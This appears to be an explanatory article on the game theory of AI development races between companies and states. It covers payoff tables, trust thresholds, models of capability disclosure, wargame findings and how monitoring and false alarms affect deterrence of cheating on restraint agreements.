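# How transparency and trust can slow a race between rival organisations

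## Why rivals race when both would rather slow down

Two AI companies that each believe the other is about to skip its safety tests are in a race, a contest in which each side gains by being first or ahead and can go faster by giving up safety or money. Testing takes time, so if only one company tests, it releases second and may lose customers and staff to a rival whose system nobody has checked. Both may therefore skip the tests, even if their managers would gladly have run them had they been sure the other company would too. Governments that build weapons against each other have had the same problem for far longer, and much of the theory comes from the study of arms races.

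Restraint here means keeping to a slower or safer course that rivals also keep to, and defection means abandoning that course, secretly or openly. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) count a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, however hard it competes on everything else. They note that racing is a problem only where coming first brings a real advantage. Many industries lack one, because late entrants can copy the pioneer and avoid its mistakes. Regulation and liability can also make an unsafe product too expensive to be worth rushing, even where speed is an advantage, as it is with new drugs. Askell and her colleagues worried that these pressures are weaker in AI.

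Each company lacks three kinds of information about the other: its capability (how far along it is), its conduct (what precautions it takes) and its intention (what it would do if trusted). A leaked test score reveals a rival's capability but not its conduct, and a company with a perfect testing record may plan to drop the tests as soon as it catches up. Transparency is the degree to which one side can learn any of this by any means, including spying. Monitoring is gathering information on a rival's conduct over time. Verification is the narrower task of judging whether a rival keeps to a stated claim or rule, using evidence that the rival cannot easily fake. Trust concerns only intention, and is the probability that one side assigns to the other preferring mutual restraint to exploiting it.

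### Two payoff tables

Whether trust helps depends on what each side wants. Game theorists represent these preferences in a table that gives each side's payoff for every combination of choices. In the tables below, the row company's payoff comes first. In the best-known case, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

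| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival will show restraint with probability p, a company gets 3p on average by showing restraint and 5p + (1 − p) by defecting. Defecting therefore yields 1 + p more, so the company does better by defecting whatever the value of p, and it gains more from defecting the surer it is that its rival will show restraint.

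Now change the payoffs so that exploiting a careful rival is worth less than joining it. This gives an assurance game, in which each side wants to show restraint if, and only if, it is confident enough that the other will. (Other names for it in the literature are stag hunt, trust dilemma and, more loosely, coordination game.)

| Assurance game | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
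| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), so 3p ≥ 2, so p ≥ 2/3.

Askell and colleagues give the same condition for any table of this shape. Solving it for p gives a threshold equal to the loss from restraining against a racer (here 2) divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from racing against a restrained rival (here 1). The trust required falls when being exploited does less harm or when mutual restraint becomes more valuable. In a single play, p can be lower than trust, because a rival that prefers mutual restraint may still race out of fear, but it cannot be higher.

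Suppose a company invites its rival's engineers to watch its safety tests, and the visit raises p, the rival's estimate of the chance that the company will hold back, from 0.5 to 0.8. In the assurance game, the value of restraint to the rival rises from 2 to 3.2 and the value of racing from 2.5 to 2.8, so the rival slows down without being threatened or paid. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same visit raises the value of restraint from 1.5 to 2.4 and the value of racing from 3 to 4.2, so the rival still races. Something has to change the payoffs in that game. The usual proposal is repeated play, in which a side that races now loses the other's restraint later, provided the other side finds out.

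### The security dilemma

Two sides in an assurance game can end up racing even if neither wants to exploit the other. One way this happens is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed in the 1970s. A state arms itself to be safe. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the arms are defensive or offensive, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

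In the assurance game, a single ambiguous purchase can be enough to start a race. Suppose a company puts the probability p that its rival is restrained at 0.75, above the two-thirds threshold. The rival then buys a large new data centre. The company estimates that a restrained rival would make such a purchase half the time, for ordinary commercial reasons, and that a racing rival would make it 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new value of p is (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 0.65. That is just under the threshold, so the company starts to race. The rival, which bought the data centre to serve its customers, now faces a competitor that is racing.

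Askell and colleagues describe the same feedback between companies and note that it also works in reverse, since a visible increase in one side's trust gives the other reason to trust more. Racing tends to block that recovery. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing promotes secrecy and makes cooperation on safety research harder, so both sides have less of the evidence that could repair trust just when they need it.

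### Which game is the AI race?

People who argue for racing usually assume that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view and rejects it, partly by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Most of the disagreement is about how large the prize is and how bad it would be to lose control of the winning system.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model both the prize for arriving first and the risk of catastrophe. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can stand in for human thought on most economic and military tasks. At equal pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which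 is below one half. Let V be the difference between the first country's prize and the second's, and let c be the loss, representing catastrophic risk, that both countries bear if either accelerates. A country that accelerates while its rival keeps a normal pace raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)V but bears the loss c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if c is larger, it is an assurance game.

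Accelerating gains (0.5 − x)V, whatever the rival does. Restraint avoids c only if the rival is restrained too, which happens with probability p. So restraint is worthwhile when pc is at least (0.5 − x)V, which sets a trust threshold for p. With x = 0.3, V = 10 and c = 3, the gain from accelerating is 2 and the required p is again two thirds. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

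Abraham and colleagues treat prize and cost as independent. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two are linked. They dispute the case for a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept its two premises, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put survival first. But a system able to overwhelm any army could also overwhelm the state that built it, if that state lost control. A nuclear-armed rival that saw its deterrent about to fail would have reason to attack before the system was finished. And whoever controlled the system at home could override every democratic check. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that a prize big enough to justify the race brings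 costs big enough to make mutual restraint better than winning, so the race is a trust dilemma.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both organisations hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a lone racer and 0 for its rival. (The printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, an organisation does at least as well by holding back as by racing when 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), which means p must be at least one ninth. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

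That conclusion depends heavily on the 10 in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China builds it otherwise, and that regards the two outcomes as equally fatal. That government would build. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90 percent confident that China would not build, compared with the 11 percent required in the table. Including the risks of war and domestic takeover in the case against building lowers the required confidence, though how far is a matter of judgement. The dilemma may well have the structure they describe and still require a great deal of trust.

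A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, identifies the point at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If winning is a gain of W and doom is a loss of D, building while the rival holds back stops being attractive once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how much a side would suffer by losing to its rival, so fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, though it does raise the trust that restraint requires.

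### When one side is ahead

All of these models treat the rivals as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, comes mainly from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If the outcome is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (coming second is no worse) to 1 (winner takes all). If there is a catastrophic loss of control, both states lose C, which may exceed 1. This happens 15 percent of the time when a state that races wins, a figure informed by expert surveys, and never when a state that pauses wins.

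Suppose two states are equally matched, luck has little effect on who wins, and each state values a safe win (W) at 1 and the harm from a catastrophe at C. If the rival pauses, pausing too gives a state a 50 percent chance of a safe win and no risk of catastrophe. Racing raises the chance of a safe win to 69.5 percent but brings a 12.3 percent risk of catastrophe, which is worth it only if C is below about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing cuts the chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18.2 percent and lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 percent, which is worth it only if C is above about 8.9. Between these two values of C, both states pausing and both states racing are stable outcomes, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

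A state's lead here is its chance of winning when both states choose the same policy. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following ranges of C as one state's lead grows.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race ("Preemption") | Either outcome is stable ("Trust") | Only the laggard races ("Subversion") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
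| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

At a lead of about 79 percent, the Subversion region replaces the Trust region. Assurance helps little there, because the laggard already knows that the leader wants to pause. It races because the leader's pause gives it an opening. A smaller prize helps at any lead. When the prize, W, is 0.7, two equal states reach the Trust region at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6.

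Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that American companies slow down while chip controls widen their lead over China. Aditya Sinha, a columnist in The New Indian Express, objected that in the Leuven model a laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when its supply of chips falls. The model's formulas support this objection over a fair range. When C is 3, a leader with a 73 percent chance of winning is in the Trust region, but if it extends its lead until that chance is 88 percent, its rival races regardless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports that laggards are drawn to unsafe development, although in its game the risk of unsafe play falls only on the player who takes it.

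The numbers in the Leuven model deserve less confidence than its regions. Its equations assume that someone always wins, even when both states pause, so a "pause" means slow and perfectly safe development. The paper doesn't estimate C, the perceived cost, but cites open letters, opinion polls and government summits as signs that it is rising. It also concedes that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

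### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a large enough disaster does not make restraint attractive, although every argument for restraint so far relies on it doing so. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe harms both sides equally. That harm then reduces the payoff from waiting as much as the payoff from deploying first, so it doesn't affect which is better. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a system at an expected loss.

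Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, which covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. In the assurance game, that means setting p to zero, and nobody disputes that racing is then the better choice. Once the rival accelerates, the shared cost c cancels in the RAND table too. Tan's result is best read as an account of what happens after assurance has failed, and it implies that frightening both sides further will not stop them from racing.

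Even then, the cancellation is exact only if a side's own restraint leaves the danger unchanged. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up, slow down or stop at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm's system gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The danger depends on the leader alone, so a leader can reduce it by stopping. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm would want to depart from). At intermediate risk, pacing, or holding back so that safety can keep up, is also an equilibrium. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not.

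The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so a risk that is intolerable for the public may still be low for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: the contest with rivals, the harm that falls on others, and discounting of the future. Better information about a rival can affect the contest but not the other two. It still matters a good deal for firms in the intermediate range. Fudenberg and Koh show that if progress stays hidden until a firm deploys its system, a defector can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

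## What happens when rivals can see each other's progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, nearly contradicts Fudenberg and Koh's finding about hidden progress. It argues that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger of a disaster. The paper calls this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from knowing something true. However, the result holds only under some conditions, and under others the paper's own formulas give the opposite result.

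### One race, three levels of knowledge

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with all values from 0 to µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

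A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A higher µ makes ability matter more compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, so when µ is 0.5 the weakest team can overtake a fully careful leader, but when µ is 10 it usually can't.

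Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium for three levels of knowledge. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than a win by an equally careful rival. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain, esε/µ, equals the expected loss, ε/n, when s = µ/(ne).

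In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x. Stronger teams expect to win and can be more cautious, so safety, s, rises with x. For two teams, gain and loss balance when es = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/(1 + e).

In the third case, everyone knows everything, and the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up gets (1 − e)s by letting it win. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ. Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore limits its safety to Δ/e, the highest level at which nobody tries to overtake it.

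Disaster risk is 1 minus the winner's average safety. On average, the most capable team has capability nµ/(n + 1) and a lead of µ/(n + 1), which gives the formulas in the third column below. The last column takes into account that safety can't exceed 1.

| What each team knows | Safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk, smaller µ | Disaster risk, larger µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(ne) | 1 − µ/(ne), if µ < ne | 0 |
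| Its own capability | x/(ne − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(ne − e + 1)], if µ < ne − e + 1 | (ne − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| All capabilities | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/[(n + 1)e], if µ < e | 1 − µ/[(n + 1)e] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[(n + 1)eµⁿ] |

For two teams, the formulas give these risks.

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
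| Its own capability | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| All capabilities | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

In every column, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But a team can hardly avoid knowing its own capability, so the practical choice is between the lower two rows. Publishing everyone's capability makes a disaster more likely in the first two columns and less likely in the third.

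### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

Learning a rival's capability can make the leading team either less or more careful. Suppose e = 1, µ = 2, and two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each knows only its own capability, the leader assumes it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.9, so the risk of disaster is 10 percent. When it learns that its lead is only 0.1, it cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 percent. If the capabilities are instead 1.0 and 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 when it knows only its own middling capability, but raises it to 0.9 when it learns that its rival is far behind.

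Public knowledge therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Its effect on average risk depends on how common each kind of race is and how the teams would have behaved without it. When µ is below e, ability matters so little that teams cut corners heavily whatever they know. Under the formulas, public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge for any number of teams if e is below 1, and equally safe if e = 1. With two teams and e = 0.5, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once µ exceeds 5/3.

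At high µ, private knowledge is safer than public knowledge, and its advantage grows as µ rises. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, but it then wins only if all the others are weak too, and the chance of this shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public knowledge, the leader takes risks if even one rival is close behind, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

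Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the exception, although their abstract omits it. They suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability and enmity are low, and to keep it private when either is high. They also point out that secrecy may hinder the trust teams would need to agree on anything better than the equilibrium.

In the model, adding competitors raises the risk when teams know either no team's capability or every team's. When teams know only their own capability, the effect depends on µ. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent at µ = 2, but lowers it slightly at µ = 4, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner among five teams is less likely to have low capability.

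### When the better team can lose

The danger of a narrow lead comes partly from an assumption that the higher score always wins. A team that is behind by a hair loses for certain, and by giving up a hair's breadth of safety it wins for certain. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but let the lower score win some of the time. They study two states building a dangerous military technology, with AI as one example. If a state's score, which they call its performance, is ahead by L, its chance of winning is

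1/(1 + exp(−mL)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins half the time at m = 0, 62 percent of the time at m = 5, 73 percent at m = 10 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck weakens the incentive to cut corners. If two states know they are exactly level and one lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss balance when safety is s = 2/(me). With e = 0.9, the states stay completely safe until m reaches about 2.2. Their safety is 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10. It falls to zero, as the older model predicts for a tie, only in a perfectly decisive race.

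The effect of public information therefore depends on m. For µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer when both states know both capabilities than when each knows only its own if m is below 6, and more dangerous if m is above 6. Public information starts to do harm only when the better performer is already a strong favourite, since at m = 6 a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.48, the average gap in capability at this µ, wins about 95 percent of the time.

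The extra harm may also be small. In the limit of a perfectly decisive race, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas apply. At these settings they give almost exactly the same risk for private and public knowledge, 49.5 percent, so any gap that opens above m = 6 must close again as m keeps rising. If µ is 2 instead, a gap remains in the limit: the risk is 38 percent under public knowledge and 30 percent under private.

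No one can measure m directly in a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end or when a technology refines an existing one. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built and had a better idea of how long it would take. Secrecy and spending grew, and the project went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. On this account, the same disclosure could ease competition early in a race but intensify it near the end.

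The paper's other historical cases differ in whether rivals' progress was public or private and whether the gap between them was large or small. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. The launch revealed a close race, and the first American satellite followed within four months. The United States made the opposite mistake in the "missile gap" of the same years, when it wrongly believed it was far behind and built weapons faster. South Africa assembled its nuclear weapons in secret and set off no wider race.

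These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and each has other explanations. South Africa also doesn't fit well as an example of a small gap, since its arsenal of about six weapons was far smaller than those of the superpowers.

### When the loser can cause the disaster too

In both models so far, only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. But the losing state may also have run dangerous tests during the race, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' choices. The winner's choice has weight γ, which ranges from 0.5 (both states matter equally) to 1 (only the winner matters).

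Lowering γ makes a disaster more likely, whatever the states know. Caution still sets a state back in the race, but more of the benefit now depends on what the other state does. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call this moral hazard and compare it to carbon emissions, where countries that bear less of the damage from their own pollution do less to reduce it. When neither state knows any capability and e is 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the safety each state chooses by up to 45 percent.

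A second, opposing effect is that weak states take more care, because their conduct now matters even if they lose. The first effect is stronger, however. With private information, states of moderately high capability become the most reckless, and they are also likely to win. The summary therefore advises that, if a loser could cause a disaster, governments concentrate on the more capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. It also warns against relying too heavily on any single model, including this one.

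### Seeing capability and seeing conduct

In both models, only teams' knowledge of capability varies. Each team picks its safety level without seeing its rival's choice, so it can't make its own caution depend on how cautious the rival is. The models therefore can't show that verifying conduct is harmful. An AI company that publishes a capability score reveals how close the race is, but neither model covers what happens when a company lets an inspector confirm to rivals that it ran its safety tests.

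The older model can show how much that second kind of information might help. If two teams have e = 0.5 and a publicly known lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 in equilibrium, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2 and its rival 0.1. If both could bind themselves to complete safety instead, the same team would still win, because the precautions would lower both scores equally. The payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5, even though each team would still know exactly how close the race is.

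Without a way to check compliance, the agreement fails. If the leader keeps its promise, the runner-up can cut its safety to just under 0.9, win, and get almost 0.9 instead of 0.5. But if the leader would see the cut in time to respond, the race returns to the old equilibrium and the runner-up gets 0.1, so it does better to keep the agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest later work on agreements that depend on the other side's behaviour, and note that information can play a different role in such agreements.

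In a newer model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology at full speed until each chooses to stop for good. Development brings a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk ends only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops the technology past the point where further progress isn't worth the danger even to a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

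If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped loses ground in the meantime and still faces the danger from its rival's work. If the average delay is too long, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In the paper's worked example, taking one unit of time as a year, this becomes possible once the delay averages more than 15 years. That threshold is very lenient, but the example also gives a continuing race a 63 percent chance of disaster each year, which makes stopping attractive. When news travels fast enough, both firms stop in finite time, and the distance by which they overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

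Even this kind of transparency can do harm. In a second version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may never be willing to stop. Two willing firms can still stop together on a known date, but with faster news each has more reason to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. At the paper's example values, if each firm gives its rival about an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop, a joint stop is possible while the average delay in the news is longer than about 2.3 years. With a shorter delay, waiting for confirmation becomes too attractive and the firms race to disaster. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months. This reversal happens only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, faster news doesn't make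 disaster inevitable again.

Whether capability can be separated from conduct also depends on what the rivals have agreed to. If they promise to slow down, their progress shows whether they are keeping the promise, so frequent capability measurements can reveal a firm that is pressing ahead. This helps explain why Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, view visible capability more favourably than Armstrong and colleagues do. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch one another and change speed throughout the race, whereas each team in Armstrong and colleagues' older model makes one choice and cannot respond.

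### What players do when they are unsure

Human players have faced a version of this problem in Intelligence Rising, a role-play game that researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years, and the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing what the others are choosing. They may keep either decision secret. A facilitator, often using dice, decides what happens as the teams approach AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

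Keeping research secret did little to prevent races. Teams spied on one another in most games, and players who thought they were ahead often discovered late that a rival had stolen their work. Many teams condemned underhand behaviour in public while practising it in private. When all research was public, the companies still almost always began to race. In quite a few games, a team learned that its rival was about to finish and attacked to stop it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that such attacks were less likely if the two sides had already made an agreement about intentions, rather than capability or conduct, that each government would keep its autonomy whoever won.

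In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players knew the field well and had argued for safety in their roles. Some groups did agree to pause development earlier, which often led to better outcomes.

The games are weak evidence about real rivals. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They deliberately made AI progress fast and designed the rules so that companies would race ahead of governments that failed to act. Many of the players were students or already worked on AI risk, and a company that loses a game doesn't lose real money or staff.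 The facilitators also didn't run matched games with and without public research, so nobody can separate the effect of openness from other effects.

In the few games that produced a deal to slow down or to build the final system jointly, the facilitator asked each party in private whether it would comply. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity tried to cheat. The facilitator made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification, but there were too few such games to tell how much effort would have been enough.

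## How monitoring deters cheating

Game theory gives the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating in a simple case, which the Intelligence Rising games couldn't show. Two companies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, once per period. In each period, a company gets c if both show restraint, p if both defect (p is now a payoff, not a probability) and d if it cheats while its rival shows restraint. The rival can discover the cheating only through monitoring, which reveals it with probability q, the detection probability. A company that catches its rival cheating defects in every later period, and the rival, which has no better reply, does the same. Both companies value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff today, with δ between 0 and 1.

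Cheating once brings an extra d − c straight away. If the rival notices, the cheat then loses c − p in every later period, and those losses are worth (c − p)(δ + δ² + δ³ + ...) today, which adds up to δ(c − p)/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × δ(c − p)/(1 − δ) ≥ d − c, so q ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c) / (δ(c − p)).

A company that plans to cheat in every period until its rival catches it faces the same condition, because each time it cheats undetected, it is in the same position as at the start.

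With the payoffs used earlier, c is 3, d is 5 and p is 1. Cheating gains 2 once and risks a loss of 2 in every later period. If δ is 0.9, the later losses are equivalent to losing 18 today, so a one-in-nine chance of detection (q ≈ 0.11) is enough to deter cheating. If δ is 0.5, they are equivalent to losing only 2, and the rival must catch every violation (q = 1). If δ is below 0.5, even perfect monitoring does not deter cheating.

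### When the race may soon be over

A company's δ can be low because it is impatient, but in a race a more important reason is that there may be no next period. If each period has a 10 percent chance of being the last, δ can't exceed 0.9 even for a perfectly patient company. If the chance is 50 percent, δ can't exceed 0.5. An inspection scheme that keeps both sides honest early in a race may therefore fail near the end, even if the inspections are just as good.

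More frequent checks can make up for some of this. Suppose a race has an even chance of ending within any given year. With yearly checks, q has to be 1. With quarterly checks, δ is about 0.84 per quarter and the required q is 0.19, which gives a 57 percent chance of catching a company that cheats all year. A lower q is enough because the cheating company has its advantage for only three months before its rival can respond.

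The formula also assumes that punishment still harms the cheater when it comes. Suppose that one period of cheating has a chance w of winning the race outright, before the rival can respond, and that winning is worth B. With δ at 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 30 in total. Even if the rival is certain to notice, cheating once is worth 5 + wB + 9(1 − w), where 9 is the value of mutual defection from the next period on. If B is 100, cheating is worth more than restraint once w exceeds about 18 percent. If w is 1, cheating is worth more for any B above 25, and no amount of monitoring will deter it. Near the end of a race, even accurate monitoring deters cheating only if it warns the rival in time to respond.

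### False alarms

Real monitoring also sometimes reports cheating when both companies have kept the agreement. Let f be the chance of such a false alarm in each period. Under permanent punishment, a single false alarm ends cooperation. If f is 5 percent, an agreement that nobody breaks has a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 periods and an 8 percent chance of surviving 50. With δ at 0.9, each company's average payoff, weighted towards earlier periods, falls from 3 to 2.38.

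False alarms weaken deterrence as well. A company that expects the agreement to collapse anyway has less to lose by cheating, and keeping its word no longer protects it fully. The condition becomes

q ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c) / (δ(c − p)) + f(d − p)/(c − p).

For the payoffs above and a δ of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.11 + 2f, so each extra percentage point of false alarms requires two more percentage points of detection. Inspectors who raise the alarm on weaker evidence increase both q and f, which helps only if q rises by more than twice as much as f.

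The rivals can limit the damage by punishing for a fixed time and then cooperating again. If q is 0.5 and f is 0.05, four periods of mutual defection after each alarm are enough to deter cheating, and the average payoff rises from 2.38 to 2.73. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter built a model of this kind for firms that collude to keep output low. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) explains that the firms in this model see only the market price, which falls when one of them overproduces but also when demand is weak. They keep to the agreed output while the price stays above a threshold. When it drops below, they all return to competitive output for a set number of periods.

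Price wars therefore break out occasionally even though no firm has cheated. The firms can work out that weak demand must have caused the low prices, since none of them has a reason to cheat in equilibrium. They still have to fight the price war, because if they ignored low prices, cheating would go unpunished.

Most empirical work on such models uses records of an American railroad cartel of the 1880s. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette, the economist Glenn Ellison found in 1994 that the cartel behaved almost like a monopoly, but he estimated that its punishments were too weak to deter cheating. He also found signs of secret price cuts, which Green and Porter's model doesn't predict.

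Rivals can also adopt more tolerant rules of conduct. The best-known rule for repeated games, tit-for-tat, starts with restraint and then copies the other side's last move. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players can take turns retaliating. A lenient rule ignores the first apparent defection, and a forgiving one returns to restraint after punishing. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, is both lenient and forgiving.

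### Noisy monitoring in the laboratory

Aoyagi and Fréchette tested the theory on 240 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 28 and their partner got 15. Each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after every period, which sets δ at 0.9. One group had perfect monitoring. In the groups with noisy monitoring, players couldn't tell for certain what their partner had done. Both saw the same number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected, plus random noise that varied in size between groups. One control group got no signal, and another saw the partner's choices but changed partners every period.

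The table gives payoffs on a scale where 0 is constant mutual defection and 1 is constant mutual cooperation.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Best symmetric equilibrium | What players earned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect monitoring) | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every period | 0 | 0.42 |

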